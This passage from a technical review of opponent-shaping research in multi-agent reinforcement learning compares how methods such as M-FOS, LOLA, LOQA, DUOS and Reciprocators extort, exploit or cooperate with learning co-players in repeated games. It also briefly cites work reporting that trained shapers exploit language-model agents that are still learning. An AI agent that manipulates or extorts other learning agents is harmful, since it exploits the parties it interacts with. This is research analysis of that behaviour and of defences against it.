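M-FOS avoids this by changing its policy. It plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner becomes cooperative, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the naive learner's gradient steps are too slow to reach the best reply before M-FOS changes its policy again.

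A simple version of the cycle shows how the attacker gains. Suppose the victim cooperates with a constant probability q, as in the worked example of LOLA's update. The slope of its return in q is +1 while the attacker plays tit-for-tat and −1 while the attacker always defects. If the attacker spends equal time on each, q rises during the tit-for-tat spells and falls during the defecting spells, so what the victim learns in one spell is wrong for the next, and q stays about the same on average. At q = 0.9, both players score −1.1 during the tit-for-tat spells. During the defecting spells, the attacker scores −0.2 and the victim −2.9. On average, the attacker scores −0.65 and the victim −2.

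An attacker with a single fixed policy can earn at most −0.5, the limit for extreme extortion, against a co-player that always finds its best reply and so never accepts less than −2. In the repeated test, M-FOS earned −0.48 against the slow learner, slightly more than any fixed policy could earn against a perfect learner.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* tests this more directly. The researchers trained the learning rule of their agent, DUOS, instead of designing it by hand, and DUOS never sees the co-player's policy. By the end of a series of 50 games, a naive learner cooperated with DUOS in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. The researchers then replayed the series with DUOS using its final policy from the start. This time the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds at the end, so the exploitation depended on the sequence of policies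 and not on the final one alone.

A victim that learns faster escapes the cycle but can still be extorted. "Model-Free Opponent Shaping" tests M-FOS against a co-player that sees the attacker's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against it, by playing a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. An extortioner whose gain over mutual defection is three times its co-player's would also earn −0.71 if the co-player always cooperated. A perfect best responder can exploit a fixed policy that forgives too much, but it is an ideal victim for extortion because it accepts any deal that beats mutual defection.

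### How solid is the result against LOLA?

Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than second-order LOLA does, and M-FOS confirms this. LOLA assumes that its co-player will take a naive gradient step, so it keeps adjusting its policy to influence a step that M-FOS never takes.

However, M-FOS found this exploit only with the genetic algorithm, which produced the −0.73. With PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 against LOLA and LOLA scored −1.02, which is mutual cooperation. Against the naive learner, PPO did better than the genetic algorithm, scoring −0.51 compared with −0.75. LOLA can therefore be exploited, but a selfish learner won't necessarily discover how.

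LOLA also beat M-FOS in one game, Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a crash. LOLA heads straight after its first update and predicts that the co-player will swerve. M-FOS started from a random policy and was too late to prevent this, so it scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. Going straight protected LOLA only when it could commit first. Two LOLA agents playing each other crashed so often that they averaged −86.

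In the Coin Game, the researchers tested M-FOS against naive learners and against itself, but not against LOLA. M-FOS sees the play and both players' rewards, but not its opponent's policy. It earned 44 points against a naive learner, which lost 25. Two M-FOS agents earned about 21 each, and two naive learners about 4 each. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* repeated the experiment and again found stronger exploitation, although only two of its three runs met the target set in advance.

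POLA shares LOLA's assumption that the co-player is naive, so a similar attack would probably work against it, but none of these experiments trained M-FOS against POLA.

### What the attacker needs to know

M-FOS has to train against its victim. With the settings used in the repeated IPD test, it trains on about 4 million series of 100 learning steps each, or roughly 400 million steps by the victim. In the IPD it also receives the victim's exact policy after every step. A real co-player would rarely allow that much training or that much access to its policy.

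Training against one kind of learner doesn't carry over well to another. The tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* includes M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners. In this version of the IPD, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The versions of LOLA and POLA in the tournament had to estimate the co-player's policy from its moves.

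| Co-player | M-FOS's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| POLA | 1.43 | 1.36 |

M-FOS gained a lot from the naive learner. Against the other two, it scored well below mutual cooperation and only slightly more than they did. To exploit LOLA or POLA, an attacker has to prepare for its target's specific learning rule.

Theoretical work on repeated games reaches a similar conclusion for a different class of learners, called no-regret learners. Over a long game, a no-regret learner could not have done much better by playing any single action throughout. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an attacker can't reliably steer a learner to the outcome the attacker wants if it knows only that the learner has no regret. The attacker also needs some information about the learner's payoffs or algorithm.

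*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, an attacker with this knowledge can earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner. This is the most it could earn by committing to one strategy and letting the learner best-respond. Against several popular algorithms, the attacker can earn more than this in some games by varying its play over time. According to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), it loses this extra gain if the learner meets a stricter standard called no-swap-regret, which means the learner could not have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurred. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that the attacker's best strategy can take a lot of computation to find, especially against certain no-regret algorithms.

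Even the stricter standard would not make the IPD fair. If we treat whole policies as the players' actions, the Stackelberg payoff is the −0.5 limit on fixed policies, which leaves the learner with −2. The guarantee protects a learner from the cycle of teaching and betrayal, but an extortioner can still take nearly all the gains from cooperation.

### Defences

The Cooperative AI Foundation's article calls LOLA and naive learning unsafe for real-world deployment because of these results. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) later reports the same kind of attack on language models, in which trained shapers exploit agents that are still learning.

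One defence is to train against attackers. The DUOS researchers repeatedly trained a new exploiter against their agent's current learning rule, added it to the pool of co-players, and continued training. They measured how much more a fresh exploiter could earn than a simple reference strategy. In matching pennies, this margin fell from 0.38 to 0.14 points per round, with a drop in all ten runs. In the IPD it fell only from 0.11 to 0.08, with a drop in three of five runs, which could be chance. But the margin in the IPD was already small, and the exploiter could see the agent's policy before every game.

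Changing the attacker's goal also works, if someone can do it. When M-FOS trained on the average reward of both players, it led every co-player in the test to full mutual cooperation. But that cooperation comes from a shared reward, as it does with BRS's self-play term.

M-FOS agents cooperate with each other even when each maximises only its own reward. They learn to do this by training first with naive co-players, which are gradually replaced by other M-FOS agents, much as Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned to extort before they learned to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that wider use of M-FOS could therefore itself protect against exploitation. But it also expects that someone could build a higher-order version that exploits M-FOS, and that defending against this with ever more powerful learners would favour whoever has the most computing power.

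## Do separately trained agents cooperate with each other?

Two agents can fail to cooperate even if neither has learned to exploit the other. Agents that learn together adjust to each other, so they can settle on any arrangement that works for that pair. An agent from another training run has adjusted to a different partner and may have learned a different arrangement.

Separately trained agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes agents that did well with their training partners in a purely cooperative game. Agents from separate runs of the same method had very different policies and often failed to coordinate when paired. Language model agents also score lower in cross-play than in self-play, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) finds that they tend to justify whatever convention they picked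 as the only natural one.

In partially competitive games, agents can also disagree about how to divide the gains. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested LOLA for this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They have in mind cases such as two companies each training an agent to negotiate for them without first agreeing on what a fair deal is.

### A game with two good outcomes

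In Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Stastny and colleagues have their agents repeatedly play a version with unequal payoffs.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both are efficient, meaning neither player can do better without the other doing worse. But player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call a game with this kind of conflict a bargaining problem.

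Fairness doesn't determine which outcome the players should choose, because reasonable standards of fairness disagree. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. A third standard, Nash welfare (the product of the two payoffs), favours choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both players can see. This gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

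Suppose one pair of agents has learned always to choose Bach and another pair always to choose Stravinsky. Both pairs do well in self-play. If player 1 from the first pair meets player 2 from the second, they choose different concerts in every round and get nothing. The other two agents also get nothing if they meet, although each chooses the concert its co-player prefers. If half of all runs end at each concert, player 1's average falls from 3 in self-play to 1.5 in cross-play, and player 2's falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

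The IPD doesn't have this problem. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and is the best outcome by all three standards. Taking turns exploiting each other would give them an average of −1.5 each. So two agents that learned to reciprocate in separate runs almost certainly aim for the same outcome.

A symmetric game can still be harder than this. Suppose the Bach concert pays 3 to the player who prefers Bach and 2 to the other player, and the other concert pays the reverse. The game is symmetric, but the players still need a shared coin flip or a rule for taking turns to split the gains evenly. Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA to fail in cross-play in this game too.

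### Why different runs reach different outcomes

In a simplified case, a small change in starting probabilities can change which outcome two naive learners reach. Suppose players 1 and 2 ignore history and choose Bach with probabilities p and q. The slope of player 1's payoff in p is 6q − 2, and the slope of player 2's payoff in q is 3p − 2. If both probabilities start at 1/2, the slopes are +1 and −1/2, so each player at first moves towards its own favourite. With very small steps, the learners end up at Bach. If p starts at 0.4 instead, they end up at Stravinsky.

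LOLA's shaping term makes both players hold out longer. At p = q = 1/2, it adds 3η to player 1's slope and subtracts 3η from player 2's, because each expects the other to give way. With η = 1/4, the value that produced reciprocity in the earlier worked example, neither gives way, so player 1 ends up always choosing Bach, player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents could remember the previous round, and pairs that trained together learned to coordinate. The simplified case therefore overstates the danger in self-play, but it still shows that shaping doesn't help the players agree on an outcome.

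### How LOLA agents did with strangers

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients in the IPD and in the repeated concert game, then paired agents from different runs. In the IPD, all of these new pairs cooperated. In the concert game, different runs had settled on different efficient outcomes, and many of the new pairs failed to coordinate.

LOLA doesn't take a standard of fairness as an input, so the researchers sorted the runs by the outcome each pair had reached. Across the bargaining games and learning methods they tested, scores fell slightly when they paired agents from different runs with the same standard, and much more when the standards differed. They had chosen the training settings that gave the best results in self-play, so the usual evaluation would have rated these agents highly.

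The IPD result is good evidence that LOLA's cooperation there isn't just a convention shared by agents that trained together. The Coin Game evidence is weaker. Agents also typically cooperated in cross-play there, but Stastny and colleagues used a lightly modified copy of the original LOLA program, in which Zhao and colleagues later reported bugs.

### Punishing a partner who is cooperating

Reciprocity can make a disagreement worse. Suppose that in the concert game, player 1 treats choosing Stravinsky as a breach, and player 2 treats choosing Bach as one. If player 1 punishes by repeating a single choice, the harsher choice is Bach, which limits player 2 to a payoff of 1. Player 2's harsher choice is Stravinsky, which limits player 1 to 2. If both punish this way, they always choose differently and get nothing in every round, even though each is only enforcing an arrangement that would have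 benefited both.

Stastny and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for repeated games. Under certain conditions, two agents can each follow a policy that is in equilibrium with a partner of its own kind, yet punish each other forever when they meet. From some round on, neither agent receives a higher payoff than the other could have limited it to by repeating a single action.

To test this in a richer game, the researchers changed the Coin Game so that two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. Collecting only cooperation coins gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. Under a standard that also counts equality, the disadvantaged player can take some disagreement coins as compensation.

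The LOLA runs provide little evidence about disagreement over standards, because nearly all of them reached similar, fairly equal outcomes. Stastny and colleagues ran a clearer test with Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent, which has one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. They trained the cooperative policy to maximize either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality. In the new coin game, these agents sometimes mistook a different standard for defection and punished co-players for moves that served an impartial standard. They didn't make this mistake in the concert game.

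The next table shows the cross-play scores. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. Agents in the "either" row and column could switch between standards.

| First player's standard | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
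| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Players with different standards scored only 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 when they swapped standards. This is probably because conflict arises only if the disadvantaged player expects compensation and the other doesn't accept that. If the disadvantaged player doesn't ask for any, neither player has a reason to punish the other. Mismatches do more harm in the concert game, where any mismatch yields no reward.

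### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to let agents switch standards, using what they call norm-adaptive policies. Each agent has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one. If its co-player seems to be following a different standard on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that it still classifies as defection.

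This raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second player was flexible, and to 0.91 when the first player was. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. But the researchers wrote the lists and the switching rule by hand, the agents knew each other's rewards, and LOLA has no such mechanism.

Flexibility also has a price, because an agent that accepts either outcome will end up with whichever one a stubborn co-player prefers. In the concert game, the designers of the agents face this choice:

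| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The bottom-right payoffs are for flexible players who settle on each concert equally often, and they leave out the rounds the players need to reach agreement. This is a game of Chicken because each player does better by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists.

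Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off completely. If Stravinsky is an equilibrium, player 1 can't earn more than 2 by insisting on Bach against a player who follows that equilibrium, because otherwise player 1 would have a reason to deviate. A policy that reaches efficient outcomes with co-players of every standard therefore can't also be in equilibrium with all of them, and some co-player can exploit it.

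*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports a tournament that includes a version of Chicken. Both players get 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. DUOS with a learning rule trained only on the iterated prisoner's dilemma didn't yield to M-FOS and earned 0.11 per round. A version trained on Chicken yielded and earned 0.98, while M-FOS earned about 3.87. A newly trained exploiter could earn 0.89 more than tit-for-tat against the version that yielded, but only 0.02 more against the one that didn't.

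### Pairing different learning rules

Few studies pair LOLA or POLA agents with agents from separate training runs. For POLA, the main evidence of this kind is the Coin Game comparison with Best Response Shaping, where two of six POLA agents exploited the others. Most other tests train two agents with different learning rules against each other from the start. These tests show whether the rules are compatible, but not whether agents that were already trained separately would cooperate when paired.

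LOLA does well in some of these tests. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, it played the IPD against a naive learner whose learned starting policy was close to tit-for-tat. LOLA scored −1.04 and its co-player −1.15, about what two LOLA agents score against each other. In Chicken, LOLA scored 0.40 and its co-player −0.42 in the same pairing.

The DUOS tournament paired LOLA with POLA. Both had to estimate the co-player's policy from its moves, and each pair played 50 games of 20 rounds.

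| Game | Payoff if both cooperate | LOLA's score | POLA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 3 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3.51 | 3.53 |

In the IPD, these scores mean that both agents defected in at least three quarters of rounds. In Chicken, they crashed in at least four fifths of rounds, and each would have done better by always swerving. They did well only in Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome but aiming for it alone is risky.

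The mismatch between the rules probably isn't the main cause of the IPD result. POLA hardly cooperated with itself under these conditions either. On a scale from 0 for the worst self-play score in the IPD to 1 for the best, POLA scored 0.06 and LOLA 0.43. LOLA also did much better with a naive learner (2.90 to the learner's 2.60) and with DUOS (2.76 to 2.58) than with POLA.

DUOS provides the best evidence that separately trained learners can cooperate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation between learning rules from different training runs developed much as it did between copies of the same rule, which cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end. But during self-play training, each DUOS agent received the average of both agents' returns, so the cooperation partly comes from a shared reward.

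Agents that shape others can also score poorly when paired with agents trained by a different method. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* reports games of IPD in the Matrix between trained agents that were no longer learning. Two Shaper agents earned about 16 points each, as did two M-FOS agents. When Shaper played M-FOS, they earned 7.3 and 5.1 respectively, not far from the 5.6 that pairs of naive learners earned. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, earned nothing against itself but 20.2 against Shaper, which earned 28.6. An agent's self-play score can therefore overstate or understate how well it does with other agents.

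When agents can use different learning rules, designers can have a reason to choose the rule that does worse when both sides use it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* paired LOLA with SOS in the tandem game. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but LOLA exploited SOS. LOLA was the better choice whichever rule the other side used, so choosing a learning rule was itself a prisoner's dilemma.

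There is even less evidence about mismatched learning rates. In the tandem experiment, both agents used the same rate for their own steps and for the steps they expected from each other. In the DUOS tournament, LOLA's look-ahead rate in the IPD equalled the naive learner's actual step size. LOLA did well there, but an agent would normally have to guess an unfamiliar opponent's rate.

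## Which later methods reciprocate more reliably?

LOLA and POLA agents simulate their co-player's learning steps, so they have to assume how fast it learns. Several later methods replace this simulation with estimates of how each move changes the co-player's return. These methods train faster and handle larger games, but few researchers have tested them against a co-player that searches for ways to exploit them.

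### LOQA

Aghajohari and colleagues' LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, replaces the simulated learning step with an assumption about how the co-player chooses its moves. A Q-value is the return a player can expect if it makes a certain move now and then plays on as usual. LOQA assumes that the co-player makes each move m with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

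π̂₂(m) = exp Q₂(m) / Σ exp Q₂(m′), where the sum covers all possible moves m′.

These Q-values depend on how player 1 responds, so player 1 can change player 2's predicted behaviour by changing its own policy. In the earlier example, player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 cooperates and b after player 2 defects. Leaving out discounting, player 2 gives up one point by cooperating and gets back 2(a − b) in the next round. If player 1 ignores what player 2 does, a − b is 0 and player 2's predicted probability of cooperating is 27%. If player 1 plays tit-for-tat, a − b is 1 and the probability rises to 73%.

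Player 1 then follows a policy gradient with one extra term:

average over games of Σₜ A₁ₜ · [∇₁ log π₁(player 1's move) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(player 2's move)].

Here A₁ₜ is player 1's advantage in round t, or how much both players' moves in that round improve its expected return. The part with π₁ is the ordinary policy gradient, and the part with π̂₂ does the shaping.

If both players in the example start at random, the ordinary part of the gradient is −0.5 for both a and b. The extra term is the product of the value of player 2's cooperation to player 1 (2), the effect of a or b on the gap between player 2's Q-values (2 or −2), and q(1 − q), which is 1/4 because player 2 cooperates with probability q = 1/2. This term is +1 for a and −1 for b, so the full gradient is +0.5 for a and −1.5 for b, which moves player 1 towards tit-for-tat. For LOLA, the gradients were −0.5 + 4η and −0.5 − 4η, so LOLA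 needed a large enough η to do the same.

LOQA has no η, but the scale of the rewards plays a similar role. If all the payoffs in the example were less than half as large, the gradient for a would be negative, because the ordinary part shrinks in proportion to the payoffs while the extra term shrinks with their square.

A LOQA agent plays a batch of games and uses the return that followed each of the co-player's moves as an estimate of that move's Q-value. A version of DiCE lets it differentiate through this estimate, and a neural network supplies the Q-values of the moves that the co-player didn't make. The agent needs the co-player's rewards but not its weights or learning rule, and it doesn't need second derivatives. It can shape only co-players whose moves roughly follow their Q-values.

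In the memory-one IPD, LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that the policy got worse if training went on too long. Once the agents cooperate in every game, they stop seeing defections and become less likely to retaliate.

In the 3 by 3 Coin Game, LOQA agents from ten runs averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. They lost 0.05 points per step against a fixed defector, while POLA agents lost 0.03. Training took two hours on one GPU, compared with eight for POLA.

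Aghajohari and colleagues also tried larger grids, up to 7 by 7. Reciprocity is harder to discover there because an agent has to take more steps to reach a coin and retaliate. They multiplied each score by the greatest possible distance to a coin to make scores comparable across grids. To pass the strictest test, agents had to earn at least 0.2 with each other and lose no more than 0.2 to a fixed defector.

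All three LOQA runs passed on every grid up to 6 by 6, and two of three passed on the 7 by 7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3 by 3. LOQA also reached easier thresholds at least ten times faster.

This is good evidence that LOQA scales better, but it exaggerates how well the agents cooperated. On the 3 by 3 grid, the greatest distance is 2, so a run could pass with 0.1 points per step, less than a third of what full cooperation earns. Aghajohari and colleagues also set the strictest threshold with LOQA's high scores in mind. They gave LOQA larger batches on the bigger grids but ran POLA and M-FOS with the settings from their public code.

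### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA's extra term to a product of advantages. The derivation has three steps:

1. Multiply the Q-values in LOQA's formula by a factor β, which sets how strongly the co-player responds to its returns, and ignore the denominator. The extra term for round t becomes β · A₁ₜ · ∇₁Q₂(player 2's move).
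2. Player 1 influences this Q-value through its moves in later rounds. By the policy gradient formula, each later move contributes player 2's advantage in that round, multiplied by the direction that makes player 1's move more likely.
3. Each product now pairs player 1's advantage in an earlier round with player 2's advantage in a later one. Group these products by the later round.

The result is a modified advantage for each of player 1's moves, where γ is the discount factor:

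A*ₜ = A₁ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁ₖ) · A₂ₜ, where the sum covers all earlier rounds k < t.

The agent follows an ordinary policy gradient with A* in place of A₁. The sum is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for player 1. Its sign and the sign of A₂ₜ determine what the extra term does:

| Recent rounds for player 1 | Player 1's current move | Effect of the extra term |
|---|---|---|
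| Better than expected | Helps player 2 | Makes the move more likely |
| Better than expected | Harms player 2 | Makes the move less likely |
| Worse than expected | Helps player 2 | Makes the move less likely |
| Worse than expected | Harms player 2 | Makes the move more likely |

In the random-start example, cooperating lowers player 1's return by 0.5 compared with its average move and raises player 2's by 1. If player 2 has just cooperated, player 1's advantage in that round was +1 on average, so the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + β. If player 2 has just defected, it is −0.5 − β. With β = 1, these values match those from LOQA's gradient.

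Advantage Alignment needs neither simulated learning steps nor DiCE. It also works when moves are continuous, such as the size of a bid, whereas LOQA's denominator then becomes an integral that agents can't compute. It keeps LOQA's assumption about how the co-player chooses moves, still needs the co-player's rewards to estimate A₂, and adds a setting to tune, β.

### Do LOLA and LOQA align advantages too?

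Duque and colleagues argue that both older methods already do this implicitly. The proof for LOQA uses the fact that it differentiates only through the Q-value of the move the co-player actually made. This gives the same products of advantages, except that each earlier advantage is also multiplied by 1 − π̂₂, the predicted probability that the co-player would have made a different move. LOQA therefore gives little weight to moves the co-player was almost certain to make.

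The proof for LOLA is weaker. LOLA's shaping term multiplies two gradients, both of which are sums over player 2's moves. Each move contributes the direction that would make it more likely. If these directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the two sums removes every pair of different moves and leaves only products of the two players' advantages.

But no policy can meet this condition. The probabilities of cooperating and defecting add up to one, so the directions that increase them are opposite, not at right angles. The published derivation also starts from the wrong term in LOLA's update, (∇₁∇₂V₁)Δθ₂, which Foerster and colleagues dropped. Agents with only that adjustment term mostly defect in the IPD. Swapping V₁ and V₂ would fix the second problem but not the first.

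The general idea still seems right. In the worked example, LOLA's gradients of −0.5 ± 4η have the same form as −0.5 ± β. Duque and colleagues have shown a close resemblance for LOLA, but the theorem doesn't establish that the methods are equivalent.

They also prove that Advantage Alignment leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, because all advantages there are zero. The argument works when neither player randomises. If the players randomise, player 1's move can still help or harm player 2, so the term that Advantage Alignment adds need not be zero. In any case, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so leaving equilibria unchanged doesn't favour cooperation.

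### From two bidders to seven harvesters

In the IPD, Advantage Alignment agents that remembered the whole game learned something close to tit-for-tat across ten runs. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them.

Duque and colleagues then tested the method in a negotiation game. Two agents divide two kinds of item, and each agent values at 5 the kind that the other values at 1. Both simultaneously bid between 0 and 5 for each item. An agent's reward for an item is its bid times its value for the item, divided by the sum of the two bids or by 5, whichever is larger.

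Each agent earns 3 if both bid 5 for both items, and 4.33 if each bids 5 for the item it prefers and 1 for the other. But an agent can always gain another 0.33 by bidding 5 for both, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Naive learners trained with PPO bid high for both items. PPO agents with shared rewards did well together, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and still did reasonably well against an agent that always bid high. But training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues used the best version from each run instead of the last.

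Their largest test was Commons Harvest Open, in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, and can zap the others. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy exploiters.

The Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained exploiter scores 1. No other method averaged more than 0.94. However, the 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs.

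The agents' behaviour depended on β:

| β | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mostly to eat apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | To guard a bush, zap anyone who approached, and eat with moderate restraint |
| 2 | Mostly to move between bushes and leave some apples on each |

Agents with β = 2 earned the most as a group, but greedy agents exploited them and they did poorly in the evaluation. The bush guards with β = 1 had the best result. Guarding a bush is a sensible defence against exploiters, but it works by keeping everyone out, so the high score is weak evidence of reciprocity.

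With more than two players, Advantage Alignment's formula adds up all the co-players' advantages and multiplies the total by how well the agent itself has recently done. Because the formula doesn't distinguish which co-player caused the agent's results, an agent hurt by one co-player's greed becomes more likely to harm the others too. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) keeps to two-player games so that an agent knows who defected and can punish only that player. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) still uses the many-player formula, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models.

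### Reciprocators

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, put a similar product into the agent's reward. They measure the influence of a player's move on another player as the other player's expected return after that move, minus the other player's average expected return over all the moves the first might have made. If a player cooperates half the time in the IPD, each cooperative move has an influence of about +1 and each defection −1.

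A Reciprocator keeps a running balance with its co-player. In each round it adds the co-player's influence on itself and subtracts its own influence on the co-player. It then receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

bonus in round t = balance after round t − 1 × own influence on the co-player in round t.

Suppose the balance is 0 and the co-player cooperates while the Reciprocator defects. The balance rises to 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets a bonus of +2 for cooperating or −2 for defecting. This difference of 4 is much larger than the one point it would save by defecting, so returning the favour immediately gives it a higher total reward, even if the co-player never changes its behaviour.

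This design needs no model of the co-player's policy or learning rule. However, the agent must be able to see everyone's moves and rewards, and researchers must choose the bonus's weight by hand. Most importantly, the design drops the purely selfish objective that LOLA and POLA keep.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that two agents with such bonuses are playing a more cooperative game. They reply that the bonus encourages an agent to influence others and doesn't reward cooperation for its own sake. That is true in one sense, since a Reciprocator earns nothing extra by cooperating with a persistent defector. But the bonus builds in reciprocity by rewarding it for its own sake.

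An experiment with a naive learner supports this reading. The Reciprocator first played something like tit-for-tat, and the learner began to cooperate. As the learner's moves became predictable, its measured influence fell towards zero and the bonus faded. The Reciprocator then started to exploit the learner. This brought the bonus back and restored cooperation, and the cycle repeated. If the Reciprocator had learned that reciprocity served its ordinary reward, it should have kept reciprocating without the bonus.

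Advantage Alignment also multiplies past benefits by present influence, so its reciprocity is partly built in. But in Advantage Alignment the product estimates what the agent will gain if the co-player responds as assumed, and the agent's goal is still its own reward.

Zhou and colleagues found that Reciprocators cooperated almost fully with every kind of learner they played against in the IPD with exact gradients.

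| Co-player | Reciprocator's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

The naive learner did much better with a Reciprocator than with LOLA (−1.52) or M-FOS (−1.88). In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points in 32 steps, and a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to favour its own coins.

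The Reciprocator did less well in the tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. In the tournament's IPD, where each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the Reciprocator scored only 1.08 against the naive learner, which scored 1.93. The Reciprocator also came last in the Coin Game, possibly because its influence on co-players takes about 25 games to appear and the tournament allowed 16.

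### Searching for a learning rule

LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Reciprocators all rely on formulas that researchers wrote by hand. DUOS, the agent in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, uses a learning rule found by search, which is a neural network with about 15,000 weights. After every 20-round match, the network takes as input how often each of the five situations of a memory-one policy came up, how often the co-player cooperated there, how likely DUOS was to cooperate, and DUOS's average reward. Its inputs also include DUOS's own payoff table. It then outputs five changes to the log-odds of cooperating, one for each situation.

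The search for the rule works like this:

1. Draw random starting policies and a co-player. Copies of DUOS and naive learners each get 40% of the weight in training, and near-constant cooperators and defectors get 10% each.
2. Play 100 matches and apply the rule after each one, with some random noise added to its five outputs.
3. Do this four times from the same starting policies. For each noisy change, compare the returns that followed with the average from the other three series.
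4. Adjust the rule's weights so that changes with better results become more likely.

The researchers repeated this 800 times, then continued for another 1,200 steps with trained exploiters among the co-players. The search never differentiates through any agent's learning, and the finished rule doesn't need the co-player's policy, rewards or learning rule. But DUOS needs long training in advance, normally for each game separately.

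The search produced learners that exploited naive learners and cooperated with copies of themselves in the IPD, but it didn't produce a formula that a person could read. In the Coin Game, the rule could only multiply an ordinary policy gradient by a number between −1 and 1, depending on which coins the players last took. The search settled on multipliers between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout, which amounts to ordinary selfish learning.

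DUOS ranked first overall among the four methods that played all five games in the tournament. The next table gives the average IPD scores. The last column leaves out games against the naive learner and is calculated from the individual pairings.

| Method | Average against all other methods | Average without the naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | 1.72 |
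| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.63 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.72 |

Much of DUOS's lead comes from exploiting the naive learner, against which it scored 3.96 points per round. Without those games, its lead over LOLA falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Different methods rarely cooperated with each other. Among the 36 pairings of the nine entrants in the full tournament, both players scored above 2.5 in only two, LOLA with the naive learner and LOLA with DUOS.

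### How hard did researchers try to exploit these agents?

Best Response Shaping was tested against a tree search designed to find profitable defections. There are no published results for any of the four later methods against such a search, and the tests they were given vary a lot in difficulty.

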